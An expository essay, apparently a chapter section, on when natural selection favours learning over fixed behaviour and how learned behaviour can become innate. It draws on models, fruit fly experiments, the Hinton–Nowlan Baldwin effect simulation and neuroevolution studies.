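Zador's other evidence is the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times larger than the human one. He reasons that human ancestors could have evolved a much larger genome, so the human genome's small size may be an advantage. But much DNA has no known function, so a longer genome need not contain more instructions. Functional DNA is also harder to maintain than DNA without a function, because selection has to keep removing copies damaged by mutation. This could limit how much wiring information is inherited even if compression did not benefit behaviour. Even a human genome 40 times larger would be about 15,000 times too small to list the brain's connections.

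## When selection favours a fixed response and when it favours learning

A genome can hold the rules for building a skilled nervous system, but selection will not necessarily favour inheriting every skill it could encode. The usual rule is that a changing environment favours learning, because a learner can adjust within its own life, while selection takes generations to adjust an inherited response. The rule fails if conditions change faster than the animal can learn. It also fails if the past gives no information about the future, because then, as *On the Evolution of Learning* points out, there is nothing to learn, and any effort put into learning is wasted.

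In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued that learning is most useful when conditions differ between generations but stay regular within each one. In those conditions, an inherited response is often out of date, while early experience remains a good guide for the rest of the animal's life.

### Stability and reliability

Stephens distinguishes how often the same action is best from how well experience predicts the best action. For example, a bird might choose between red and yellow berries, one of which is always harmful.

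- Stability, *s*, is the probability that red berries are the safe ones. Let red be safe at least half the time.
- Reliability, *r*, is the probability that the colour favoured by the bird's experience is the safe one.
- *k* is the cost of learning, measured in the same units as correct choices.

A bird that always eats red berries is right with probability *s*, and a bird that follows its experience is right with probability *r*. Selection therefore favours learning when *r* − *k* is greater than *s*. With a cost of 0.05, the winners are:

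| | Experience is right 90% of the time | Experience is right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Red is safe 95% of the time | Fixed response (0.95 against 0.85) | Fixed response (0.95 against 0.50) |
| Red is safe 60% of the time | Learning (0.85 against 0.60) | Fixed response (0.60 against 0.50) |

In the more changeable environment, shown in the lower row, selection favours learning only if experience is reliable. If red berries are safe only 60% of the time, a bird that always eats them will be wrong 40% of the time, but a bird that trusts poor evidence will be wrong more often.

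### A worked example with a period of inexperience

An animal also has to gain its experience before it can use it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an animal makes 100 decisions in its life. It makes the first 10 at chance, so half of them are right. After that it is right 90% of the time. Learning costs it 0.05 per decision throughout. Its average payoff is:

(10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.9) / 100 − 0.05 = 0.81

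Learning therefore beats a fixed response only if that response is right less than 81% of the time.

The threshold depends on how long the animal lives. An animal that has to learn makes four fewer correct decisions because of inexperience, whatever its lifespan, so its average accuracy over *L* decisions is 0.85 − 4/*L*, provided that *L* is at least 10. The average is 0.65 over 20 decisions and almost 0.85 over 1,000. It never exceeds 0.85, so a fixed response that is right 90% of the time would do better than learning however long the animal lived.

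Rapid change has the same effect as a short life. If the best action switches after every 20 decisions, and the learner has to start again from chance each time, it averages 0.65. If the best action switches after every 10, the learner averages 0.45 and would do better to stick to one action, which is right half the time. A real learner might do even worse, because it would keep relying on outdated experience for a while after each switch.

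These averages can understate the value of learning when a whole population faces the same conditions at once. Suppose that the best action stays the same for a lifetime, that a fixed response is right in nine generations out of ten, and that a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.1. The fixed response then averages 0.91, while the learner gets 0.82 in every generation. But numbers of descendants multiply from one generation to the next, so long-term growth depends on the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten values multiplied together. The one bad generation lowers this to 0.79 for the fixed response, below the learner's 0.82, so the learner's descendants eventually outnumber the others.

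### Breeding fruit flies that learn

Mery and the evolutionary biologist Tadeusz Kawecki set up conditions of this kind for fruit flies. They kept eight experimental and eight control populations of about 150 adults each, and reported on 51 generations. In each generation, the females could lay their eggs on an orange-juice jelly or a pineapple-juice jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies offered to the experimental flies also contained bitter quinine, and the flies laid less than 2% of their eggs on it. The researchers then supplied fresh jellies without quinine. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid between the sixth and ninth hours on the fruit that had not been paired with quinine.

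The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so a fixed preference for either fruit would have been right only half the time. But the taste of quinine always predicted which fruit to avoid later. In the model's terms, stability was 0.5 and reliability was 1, the most favourable conditions possible for learning. The control flies never encountered quinine, so they had no cue to learn from.

At first, training had no detectable effect on where the flies laid their later eggs. From about generation 15, the experimental flies consistently avoided the fruit that had been bitter. Without training, they still chose between orange and pineapple as the control flies did, so their inherited preference had not changed. Instead, they learned faster and remembered for longer. A single 45-minute training session changed their choice, whereas control flies needed three or five sessions. After five sessions,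 both kinds of fly had learned equally well, but the control flies showed no detectable memory two hours later, while the experimental flies still remembered after three hours.

The experimental flies also did better with two other fruits, apple and tomato. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, adds that they were better at associating a smell with being shaken, although this involves a different sense and a different behaviour. Mery estimated that by generation 23 their learning gave them a 15% advantage over the control flies in geometric mean fitness under these conditions.

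This experiment shows that learning can evolve quickly when conditions favour it, but not what happens when the best action is more stable or experience is less reliable. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, varied both factors in an experiment on fruit flies that ran for 30 generations. According to Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, the interaction between the two factors determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. This is the best direct evidence that how much the environment changes does not by itself reliably predict whether learning will evolve.

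There are few other direct tests. In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) explain that comparisons between wild species require assumptions about past environments that nobody can check. They also criticise the inconsistent definitions of "change" across models. In Mery's experiment, the best action changed between generations. In *Risk-sensitive learning is a winning strategy for leading an urban invasion*, a model of how birds called grackles forage, the best action can change from one choice to the next, and a separate setting controls how often the best choice goes unrewarded on a given day. A finding that "change favours learning" in one of these cases need not hold in the other.

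### What learning costs

The most familiar disadvantage of learning is inexperience. Mery mentions bumblebees, which need practice to handle a new kind of flower efficiently, and fledglings that die because they are not yet good at finding food. In the worked example, this disadvantage comes from the ten decisions the learner makes at chance.

Nervous tissue also uses a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and Kawecki notes that the share can reach 50% in infants. An animal that uses more energy on its brain has less left for growth, eggs or defence against disease. If learning requires more nervous tissue, the capacity to learn could reduce fitness even in an animal that never uses it.

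Mery and Kawecki tested whether the flies they had bred to learn well were at a disadvantage when competing for food. Fruit fly larvae often compete for small patches of it. They put ten eggs from one of their populations in a vial with ten eggs from a white-eyed laboratory strain, and later counted the adults of each kind. When food was plentiful, the good learners did as well as the control flies. When food was scarce, control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, and good learners about 55% in theirs. None of these larvae had taken part in a learning task.

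The researchers crossed the selected populations with one another to test whether inbreeding had weakened them. Crossing should have restored any vigour lost to inbreeding, but the crossed flies competed no better. Mery concludes that genes that improve learning probably also make larvae worse competitors, but could not completely rule out that harmful genes had spread because they lay close to useful ones on the chromosomes.

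Other experiments make that explanation less likely, because the trade-off also appears when researchers select for the other trait instead of for learning. Kawecki describes flies bred to survive on very poor food, which became worse learners than their controls. Similarly, breeding for better learning shortened females' lives by 15% and males' by 10%, and flies bred to age more slowly learned poorly. The effect on ageing may matter little in nature, since few wild flies live long enough to grow old. Competition between larvae probably matters much more.

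Better learning impaired only some of the flies' other traits. Kawecki reports no difference between good learners and control flies in body size, development time, survival from egg to adult or the fertility of young females under good conditions. Two other breeding experiments found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasitic wasps.

Using the ability to learn can itself reduce reproduction. Mery gave flies a new learning task every day for 24 days, using quinine to make orange bitter one day and pineapple the next, so the flies had to keep revising what they had learned. Other flies from the same populations were kept in the same way but without quinine. Among flies bred for learning, those with daily tasks laid significantly fewer eggs than those without. The tasks made no such difference among flies not bred for learning, which suggests that learning, rather than contact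 with quinine, was responsible. Deaths may explain some of the decline, because Mery counted the eggs in each cage without tracking how many flies were still alive.

The good learners' performance also declined in the later part of the 24 days. Flies of the same age that had rested on ordinary food showed no such decline, so age does not explain it. However, only two of the five populations showed a significant decline when Mery analysed them separately.

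These demands on resources help explain why wild flies have not evolved to learn better, although they have the genetic variation to do so. They also make learning less advantageous when conditions change often within a lifetime, since each time a fly revises what it has learned, it uses resources that could have gone into eggs. Better learning can still evolve in a constant environment. Mery found that learning improved even in flies selected to choose the same fruit in every generation, an experiment discussed in the next section.

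### The argument from competence at birth

Zador compares two species to argue that selection strongly favours ability at birth. One is born with 98% of its adult ability, while its competitor is born with 50% and needs a month of learning to reach the same adult level. All else being equal, the first species will outcompete the second because more of its young survive the first month and it can breed sooner.

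Shuvaev and colleagues put the survival part of this argument into an equation:

*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*) × [1 − *α*(1 − *c*(*t*))]

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that an animal is alive at time *t*, and *c*(*t*) is the share of its responses that are correct at that time. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how dangerous mistakes are. An animal that gets every response wrong dies with probability *α* at each step, and one that makes no mistakes always survives.

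Applying this to Zador's two species shows how much the result depends on *α*. Suppose each step is a day, and the learner improves by an equal amount each day, from 50% to 100% over 30 days, while the other species stays at 98%.

| Danger of mistakes (*α*) | Born at 98%, alive after 30 days | Born at 50%, alive after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 93% |

When mistakes are dangerous, newborns that are already competent survive at twice the rate of those that have to learn. When mistakes are a tenth as dangerous, that advantage shrinks to about 7%, and a learning species could make up the difference if its adults left 8% more young.

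In the simulation by Shuvaev and colleagues, animals with high innate ability completely replaced those that had to learn everything, within several dozen generations. The model's assumptions largely guarantee this result, because the task never changes, innate ability has no drawbacks, and learning brings no benefit that an animal could not have inherited.

Many mammals are helpless for weeks or years after birth, but selection should have prevented this if early competence mattered as much as the model implies. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explain this. Parental care could be part of the explanation, because parents feed and guard their young, which makes early mistakes less dangerous and so lowers *α* in the equation. Brush-turkey chicks have no such protection and are competent almost at once, as this explanation would predict.

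Zador recognises that learning may lead to better adult performance than inheritance could if the environment changes within an individual's life. An animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit trees near its home are. Helplessness at birth could also have causes unrelated to the benefits of learning. Kawecki suggests that human babies may be born at an earlier stage of development than other apes partly because their large heads make birth difficult.

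### When learning takes too long

In the examples so far, selection favours a fixed response because it is usually right. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) shows that a fixed response can be best even when it is often wrong, if finding the right one would take too long.

They analysed an agent that chooses repeatedly between two options for the length of its life. One option always pays 0. The other pays an average amount that stays the same throughout the agent's life but differs between lives. Two numbers describe the problem:

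- *σ*ₚ measures how much the uncertain option's average differs between lives. Across all lives, these averages follow a bell curve centred on −1 with standard deviation *σ*ₚ.
- *σ*ₗ measures how much single payments vary around the average within a life. The larger it is, the more trials the agent needs to estimate the average.

Each trial of the uncertain option costs the agent 1 on average, compared with the safe option. Whether the trials are worthwhile depends on what the agent can gain from them in the time it has left. For a life of 100 choices, three cases illustrate the calculation:

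1. If *σ*ₚ is 0.5, the uncertain option is better in only 2% of lives. Even if a single trial revealed its average exactly, that knowledge would be worth only 0.42 over the remaining 99 choices, which is less than the trial costs. The agent should always take the safe option.
2. If *σ*ₚ is 1, the uncertain option is better in 16% of lives. Exact knowledge after one trial would be worth 8.2, so the agent should explore if it can learn quickly.
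3. If *σ*ₚ is 1 but *σ*ₗ is 10, single payments reveal very little. Ten trials cost 10, and what the agent learns from them is worth less than 0.01 over the remaining 90 choices. The agent should again always take the safe option.

In the third case the environment varies as much as in the second, and knowing the better option would be just as valuable, but the agent does not live long enough to find out which it is. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that hard-coded behaviour should include responses that are too complex to learn in time, as well as those that always work. A longer life makes learning worthwhile under a wider range of conditions.

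The researchers then checked whether artificial networks would arrive at the same strategies. Each network had recurrent connections, which let it remember earlier rewards without changing its weights. This use of memory within a life of fixed length, such as 100 choices, was the inner loop. The outer loop adjusted the weights over many lives. Depending on the training conditions, the networks either explored and then chose, or took the safe option every time, largely as the mathematics predicted. The outer loop used gradient descent, so the experiment shows that an optimiser can find these strategies, but not that mutation and selection would.

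The change between a fixed response and learning was abrupt. Close to the boundary, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Learning was slightly better there, yet some networks never tried the uncertain option, while others explored and learned. Both strategies were local optima, so which one a network reached depended on its starting weights.

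An evolving population can also get stuck at such a peak. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* simulates animals that spend part of their lives learning, which leaves less time for foraging. The simulations start with random networks that gain nothing from learning at first, so the learning period can shrink to zero before the networks become able to use it. To prevent this, the researchers fixed the learning period for the first 10,000 generations and only then let it evolve. Learning then persisted under a broad range of conditions because its benefits outweighed the lost foraging time.

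### Brain size, seasons and energy

Some biologists think that large brains evolved because they help animals cope with changing conditions, an idea known as the cognitive buffer hypothesis. The expensive brain hypothesis adds that brains can evolve to be larger only if the animal takes in more energy or uses less elsewhere. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) used neuroevolution to compare the two hypotheses.

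Their agents moved around a grid, eating food of some colours and avoiding poison of others. A trial lasted 100 steps and had between one and four seasons, each with its own colours for food and poison. In every generation, 150 agents learned by reinforcement learning for 1,000 trials before the researchers scored them, and the best 15 became parents. Offspring inherited the structure and starting weights of their parents' networks but nothing the parents had learned. In half of the experiments, larger networks used more energy, and a network that had doubled from its original size used extra energy equivalent to one item of food per trial.

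Without this penalty on size, networks grew to about the same size however many seasons there were. With it, networks were smaller in the environment with four seasons than in those with one or two. Agents found less food when there were more seasons, and a statistical analysis suggested that this shortage accounted for the smaller networks. The result supports the expensive brain hypothesis, since a variable environment may provide too little food to sustain the larger brain that might help an animal. In every environment, the penalty made networks smaller but agents collected about as much food, so it also removed some unneeded size.

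The study is weaker evidence about learning itself. All the agents learned, and the researchers measured the size of their networks, not how much they relied on experience. Each colour also kept its meaning throughout a run of 400 generations, so the best response to it never changed. More seasons only gave the agents more colours to tell apart. By the measure of stability used above, a fixed response could have worked even in the environment with four seasons.

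## How learned behaviour can become innate

In the flight example, an animal that inherited a flight distance of 17 metres learned to flee at 26 metres, but its young started again at 17. Its descendants could still come to flee at 26 metres without learning. Some of them will inherit a slightly longer distance by chance. Those animals have fewer narrow escapes while they learn, so more of them survive to breed. If this continues for enough generations, the inherited distance approaches the one that earlier generations had to learn.

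The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed a process of this kind in *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896). Conwy Lloyd Morgan and the palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn published much the same idea that year. Biologists now call it the Baldwin effect, although *How learning can change the course of evolution* points out that their definitions differ in breadth. The broad definition covers any influence of learning on genetic evolution, while the narrow one covers only cases in which a once-learned behaviour becomes innate.

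### Baldwin, Lamarck and Waddington

Lamarck's theory needs a way for a new habit to alter what the offspring inherit, whereas in Baldwin's theory learning only affects which animals survive. Baldwin explained in *Determinate evolution* that individual adjustments keep certain animals alive, which gives inherited variations in the same direction time to appear and spread. According to the philosopher David Papineau, the aim was to find a Darwinian process that could mimic Lamarckism without its discredited claim that learning changes the genes.

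Suppose one of two identical twins practises fleeing and the other never meets a predator. If both survive and breed, their young should differ in their innate tendency to flee under Lamarck's theory, but not under Baldwin's.

Lamarckian inheritance would also be hard to carry out. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, point out that genes affect behaviour through a long and complicated process of development. To pass on a learned skill, an animal would have to work backwards from its new neural connections to the genetic changes that would produce them. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent to do this on a computer, but animals have no known way to do so.

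The biologist Conrad Waddington described a related process called genetic assimilation, in which a trait that at first develops only in response to an environmental stimulus evolves to develop without it. In an experiment reported in *Selection of the genetic basis of an acquired character*, he kept fruit fly pupae at 40 °C for four hours. About 40% of them developed wings without a crossvein, a short vein that normally joins two longer ones. He bred one line from the flies that lacked the vein and another from those that had it, and repeated the heat treatment in each generation. After 15 generations, over 90% of the heated flies in the first line lacked the vein, compared with under 16% in the second. In the twelfth generation, some flies in the first line lacked the vein without being heated.

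The likely explanation is that flies differ genetically in how easily heat disrupts the vein, and that selection brought together the genes that make disruption easy, until some flies had so many that the vein was disrupted even without heat. *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* recounts that Waddington failed to repeat the result with inbred flies, which have little genetic variation. New mutations can also contribute, according to a Genes to Genomes report on a modern repetition of the experiment that used DNA sequencing.

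Crispo (2007), in *The Baldwin Effect and Genetic Assimilation*, complains that people often confuse the two processes. In the Baldwin effect, flexibility helps individuals survive in a new environment, and selection then acts on whatever inherited variation they have. In genetic assimilation, selection on development makes an induced trait appear reliably. This happened in Waddington's flies, although they learned nothing and losing a vein did not help them survive. The Baldwin effect in its broad sense does not always make a learned behaviour innate. Young archer fish learn to knock down insects with a jet of water by watching others. Their eyes have evolved to see airborne insects accurately from below the surface, and Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020), in *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity*, presume that this happened after the fish had begun to hunt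 in this way. If so, learning guided the evolution of the eye, but the fish still have to learn to shoot.

### Twenty genes and a thousand guesses

Hinton and Nowlan turned Baldwin's verbal argument into a computer simulation of a problem that selection can hardly solve alone. A neural network has 20 possible connections, and it is useful only if all 20 are right. A network with 19 right is no better than one with none, so the fitness landscape is flat apart from a single peak.

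The simulation works as follows:

1. Create 1,000 individuals with 20 genes each, one per connection. Each gene has one of three forms, or alleles. A 1 sets the connection correctly, a 0 sets it incorrectly, and a ? provides a switch that the individual can set either way. At the start, a quarter of the alleles are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are ?.
2. Let each individual set all its switches at random, up to 1,000 times. If the whole network is ever right, the individual keeps those settings and stops guessing.
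3. Give each individual a fitness that depends on how soon it succeeded.
4. Choose parents with a probability proportional to their fitness. Each child gets the first part of its genome from one parent and the rest from the other. It inherits each ? as a ?, without the setting that its parent found.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, write the fitness of an individual that succeeds on guess *g* as:

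fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − *g*/1000)

An individual born with all 20 connections right has a fitness of 20, one that gets them all right on guess 500 has a fitness of 10.5, and one that never does has a fitness of 1.

A single 0 makes success impossible, and the chance that a starting genome contains none is 0.75²⁰, or about 3 in 1,000. A genome with ten 1s and ten switches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, so its chance of finding the right one within 1,000 guesses is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. Most starting genomes without a 0 have more than ten switches and so a smaller chance. On average, the starting population contains about 0.6 successful learners, so one usually appears within a few generations.

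Learning gives selection a slope to follow. The table shows the average fitness of genomes that contain no 0.

| Number of switches | Chance of success within 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6% | 1.6 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 6 | Nearly 100% | 18.8 |
| 2 | Nearly 100% | 19.9 |
| 0 | Right from birth | 20 |

Without learning, every genome in the table except the last would have a fitness of 1. When individuals can learn, inheriting 1s in place of two of twelve switches more than doubles expected fitness. Hinton and Nowlan compare evolution with learning to searching for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

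In the simulation, the 0s vanished quickly. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) puts this at about 20 generations, by which time the simulation had produced some 20,000 individuals, far fewer than the million-plus ways to arrange twenty 1s and 0s. The population then settled at about 55% 1s and 45% switches. Hinton and Nowlan explained the remaining switches by weak selection, since an individual can set the last few in a handful of guesses. The table supports this explanation, because it shows that replacing the last two switches with 1s raises fitness by less than half a percent.

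But weak selection cannot fully explain why nearly half the genes remained switches. An individual with nine switches would gain about 30% in average fitness by inheriting a 1 in place of one of them. The model's lack of mutation is probably part of the reason. If the early successful learners, from which most of the population descends, all have a switch at some position, the 1 for that position may disappear, and selection then cannot replace the switch.

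Hinton and Nowlan also assume that an individual can recognise the right network when it finds it, and they acknowledge that this ability has to exist before learning can guide evolution.

### From learned to innate

Fontanari and Santos objected that these runs had shown only that selection favours the ability to learn. Showing that a learned solution had become innate would require the switches to disappear too. They therefore continued the simulation until every genome in the population was the same, or until some position no longer had a 1 in any genome, and repeated it at least 100,000 times for each setting.

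With the original settings, the fully innate solution took over in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. Without learning, the estimated probability was about 10⁻⁷, roughly a million times smaller. Such events are too rare to count in practice, so Fontanari and Santos extrapolated from a curve fitted to populations that started with more 1s.

The size of this advantage depends heavily on the starting population. In the comparison without learning, half the genes were still switches that no individual could use, so only a quarter of the alleles were right. If a population without learning starts with equal numbers of 1s and 0s and no switches, the same curve gives a probability of about 14%, nearly as high as with learning. If only a tenth of the alleles are 1s and a tenth are 0s, learning improves the chances by 24 orders of magnitude. Learning therefore matters most when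 the right alleles are scarce. Such scarcity seems plausible for a new behaviour, but the model doesn't show how scarce the right alleles usually are.

Santos and Fontanari had also corrected a mistake in the original argument in earlier work. Hinton and Nowlan thought that without learning, the right combination of genes could never spread because mating would keep breaking it up. In fact, the combination spreads quickly once it appears, but it is unlikely to appear in the first place.

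Learning can also be too easy for the solution to become innate. If individuals have very many guesses, each guess reduces fitness only slightly, so those born with the solution have almost no advantage. Hardly any individuals succeed if they have very few guesses. The innate solution was most likely to take over when the limit was about 2⁰·⁴ᴸ guesses, where L is the number of genes, or roughly 250 guesses for 20 genes. When Fontanari and Santos let each individual inherit its own limit, between 1 and 2,000, selection favoured high limits instead, because a higher limit reduces the fitness penalty for each guess.

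Neither study shows that problems like this occur in nature. Fontanari and Santos think structures that are useless until complete are unlikely to exist. Hinton and Nowlan accept that the effect is of little interest to biologists who believe fitness landscapes already have gentle slopes.

### How learning can hide genetic differences

On a landscape with slopes, learning can slow genetic change. If a badly equipped animal can learn to do nearly as well as a well-equipped one, selection favours the better genes less strongly. Biologists call this the hiding effect. In *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect*, Ancel (2000) argued that models in which learning speeds up evolution had assumed an extreme landscape, with one good design and all others equally bad. In her own models, the result depended strongly on the shape of the landscape and on where the population started.

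Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, found a rule that covers both outcomes. They define a gain function:

gain(*x*) = fitness with learning / fitness without learning

Here *x* is the inherited value of a trait, such as flight distance. Learning speeds up genetic change if the gain increases towards the better inherited values, slows it if the gain decreases, and has no effect if the gain stays the same.

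For example, suppose that half the animals in a population inherit a flight distance of 10 metres and half inherit 20, while the best distance is still 30. The fitness formula from the first section gives these results:

| Learning | Young per 10-metre animal | Young per 20-metre animal | Average inherited distance in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.78 | 16.2 m |
| Every animal moves halfway to 30 metres | 1.78 | 1.94 | 15.2 m |
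| Only the 20-metre animals learn, and flee at 25 | 1.11 | 1.94 | 16.4 m |

The average inherited distance starts at 15 metres. When every animal learns, those that inherited 10 metres gain 60% and those that inherited 20 metres gain 9%, so selection barely changes the inherited distance. When only the 20-metre animals learn, perhaps because the others die before they can, learning widens the difference between the two groups, and the inherited distance increases faster than it would without learning.

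Learning helps the animals most in the case where it slows evolution most. The average number of young is 1.44 without learning, 1.86 when every animal learns and 1.53 when only half do. Ancel similarly found that higher fitness need not accompany faster evolution, so faster evolution alone can't explain why flexible behaviour evolved.

Paenke and colleagues applied their rule to an earlier model by Daniel Papaj, in which insects have to accept the only plant available. Each insect inherits a response between 0 and 1, where 1 is best, and the response moves towards 1 with practice. Without learning, insects born with responses of 0.2 and 0.6 have fitnesses of 0.36 and 0.84. With 100 trials at one of the model's learning rates, their fitnesses rise to about 0.98 and nearly 1, so learning shrinks the advantage of the insect born at 0.6 from more than 100% to about 1%.

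The rule compares relative gains. Learning that moves every individual the same distance towards the best response therefore speeds up evolution only if each further step along the fitness curve multiplies fitness by a larger factor than the last. A curve can get steeper without meeting this condition. An S-shaped curve never meets it, and in simulations such learning slowed evolution on the whole curve, including the part that was getting steeper.

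Hinton and Nowlan's model contains both effects. Among genomes with ten or twelve switches, learning reveals differences that selection could not otherwise act on. But it removes almost all of the advantage of being born with the complete solution when the other genomes have only one or two switches. Learning therefore helps the population find the solution quickly but delays the point at which it becomes fully innate, which is consistent with the long average wait of 2,026 generations.

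The gain function predicts the average change over one generation in a population climbing a single slope. It cannot predict how long a population will take to cross a valley between two peaks, because that depends on rare events.

### Orange, pineapple and quinine

Mery and Kawecki tested the interaction between learning and evolution in living flies. They used much the same procedure as when they had bred flies to learn, except that the right fruit never changed.

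The experiment had four treatments, each beginning with eight lines. The favoured fruit was always orange in two treatments and always pineapple in the other two. For each fruit, one set of lines had no way of learning which jelly to choose, so selection could act only on inherited preference. The other set could learn, because the unfavoured jelly at first contained quinine. In a further set of control lines, the favoured fruit alternated between orange and pineapple each generation.

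After 23 generations, the researchers measured the flies' innate preferences by offering them both jellies without quinine.

| Favoured fruit | Share of eggs on it at the start | After selection without learning | After selection with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |
| Pineapple | 42% | 47% | 55% |

Mery and Kawecki (2004) therefore conclude, in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, that learning helped the innate preference for pineapple to evolve but hindered the evolution of the preference for orange. Both differences were statistically significant, though not by much (*p* = 0.02 for pineapple and 0.04 for orange).

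An accidental insecticide poisoning then killed 14 of the 39 remaining lines in generation 27. When the researchers repeated the tests in generation 46, only four lines remained in each of the pineapple treatments. The difference for pineapple was still significant (*p* = 0.009), while the difference for orange was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

The ability to learn also improved in the lines that had quinine, and not in the others, even though the same choice was best in every generation. Learning can therefore evolve even when conditions stay the same. As long as inherited preference is far from perfect, a fly that learns can lay more of its eggs in the right place. Papaj had predicted that this advantage would disappear once inherited preference became nearly complete, but the preference in these flies never reached that point.

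One result remains unexplained. The flies selected for pineapple had to learn to avoid orange in every generation, yet in tests they learned to avoid pineapple much better than orange. Their memory of bitter orange seems to have faded within a few hours, which is the opposite of what selection should have produced.

### Why the two fruits gave different results

Mery suggests that learning changes behaviour most in flies without a strong preference for either fruit. A fly that already avoids the bad fruit has little left to learn, while one that strongly prefers it rarely visits the good fruit and may need many bad experiences before it changes. The gain from learning would be greatest somewhere in the middle. Flies selected for pineapple started below the middle, at 42%, so a stronger inherited preference increased what they gained from learning. Flies selected for orange started above it,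 at 58%, so a stronger preference reduced their gain.

Paenke and colleagues simulated flies with a gain function of this shape and got the same pattern, with faster evolution for pineapple and slower for orange. The simulation shows that the explanation is consistent but not that it is right, because they chose a function that peaks at 50% and made it as steep as they could around the starting preferences. The real flies' preferences began only eight percentage points on either side of 50%, so the benefit of learning would have to change sharply over a narrow range. Mery considers it too early to accept the model even for these flies.

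It also doesn't explain why selection without learning raised the preference for orange by 14 percentage points but the preference for pineapple by only five. Another of Mery's suggestions might explain the difference. Female fruit flies like to lay eggs where others have laid them. If most flies choose orange, a fly that inherits a preference for pineapple may lay on orange too, and selection cannot then favour its genes. If the flies learned to avoid orange, most would lay on pineapple, and a fly that inherited the preference could act on it. However, an initial preference of 58% may be too weak to concentrate the eggs much on one fruit.

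Quinine might also have harmed the eggs that flies laid later, which would have further favoured flies in the learning treatment that avoided orange from the start. Mery saw no loss of fertility or survival from quinine in the first generations but could not rule out such harm. Harm to later eggs would not easily explain the weaker preference for orange in the other learning treatment.

The pineapple lines are direct evidence that learning can speed up the evolution of an innate preference, but they do not show a learned behaviour becoming fully innate. Without quinine, these flies still laid about 45% of their eggs on orange, and both their inherited preference and their reliance on learning had grown.

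### Programs that came to rely on a learner

*Relocating Nonlinearity* (Le, 2026) shows how far the hiding effect can go. The study used genetic programming, a kind of evolutionary algorithm whose genomes are small computer programs. In most of the experiments, a separate learner used examples with known answers to learn how to turn each program's output into the right answer. Selection acted on the accuracy of the learner's answers. The learner was trained afresh for every program, so programs inherited nothing it had learned.

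Several of the tasks were odd-or-even problems like the earlier rule with 20 cues, so selection had no gradual path to the answer. In one task, eight inputs are each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of four of them. A program can solve this alone by multiplying those four inputs. With a learner, the program only needs to add them, because the learner can memorise the right answer for each of the five possible sums: +1 for −4, −1 for −2, +1 for 0, −1 for 2 and +1 for 4.

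Learning made success much more likely. Programs paired with a random forest, a learner that combines the answers of many simple decision rules, solved this task completely in 30 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 30 for programs without a learner.

Le measured the programs' innate performance by removing the learner and checking whether the sign of each program's own output was right. Over 100 generations with the random forest, average accuracy after learning rose from 71% to 100%, while innate accuracy fell from 71% to 39%, which is worse than guessing. Selection did not depend on whether a program gave the right answer unaided, so programs that were more useful to the learner replaced those that did.

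Le looked for the same pattern in 63 combinations of tasks and learning methods, including some without any learner. The gap between innate and learned performance widened in 44 of them. Innate performance caught up in only four, and three of those had no learner, so all of their performance was innate. Something learned therefore became innate in only one case.

These conditions were unfavourable to innateness, because the learner received the correct answers and its fitness wasn't reduced by the time or mistakes that learning involved. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, by contrast, each guess lowered fitness, so an individual born with the solution had at least a small advantage. Le cites Giles Mayley's earlier conclusion that a learned trait becomes innate only when the fitness lost through learning outweighs the protection that learning gives to poorer genes. The new result fits that conclusion,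 but it doesn't show what would happen if learning lowered a program's fitness, because it didn't in any of the experiments.

The kind of learner also mattered. On the easiest task, where the answer was one of the inputs, about 27% of runs with a random forest ended with a program that was right on its own, compared with 3% of runs with linear regression. Linear regression can only rescale and shift a program's output. Le's explanation is that it can therefore correct any rescaled or shifted version of the answer, so all those versions score equally well and selection does not favour the one that needs no correction.

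### The conditions for each outcome

Learning can speed up or slow down genetic change, but this effect does not determine whether a behaviour becomes innate. Learning speeds up change when individuals with better genes gain proportionally more from it, for example when only those born with most of the behaviour can learn the rest, and slows it when individuals with worse genes can catch up by learning. The behaviour becomes fully innate only if being born with it remains better than learning it. Learning must therefore be slow, risky, unreliable or demanding in energy, but not so difficult that it doesn't help at all.

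The population also needs inherited variation in the right direction, as Waddington's failure with inbred flies suggests, and the behaviour has to stay useful for long enough to become innate. Morgan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which flexibility declines so slowly that the environment is likely to change again before it is lost. They also cite a model in which a learned behaviour may have to become widespread before selection for genes that support it can outweigh the effects of chance.

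Some parts of a behaviour can meet these conditions better than others. Morgan and colleagues simulated 1,000 organisms that could each acquire ten traits. For each trait, an organism had either an allele that guaranteed the trait or one that left it to be learned. In the basic version of the model, learning succeeded half the time. Selection always favoured the allele that guaranteed the trait, but mutation kept restoring the one for learning, so the population settled at a mixture of the two.

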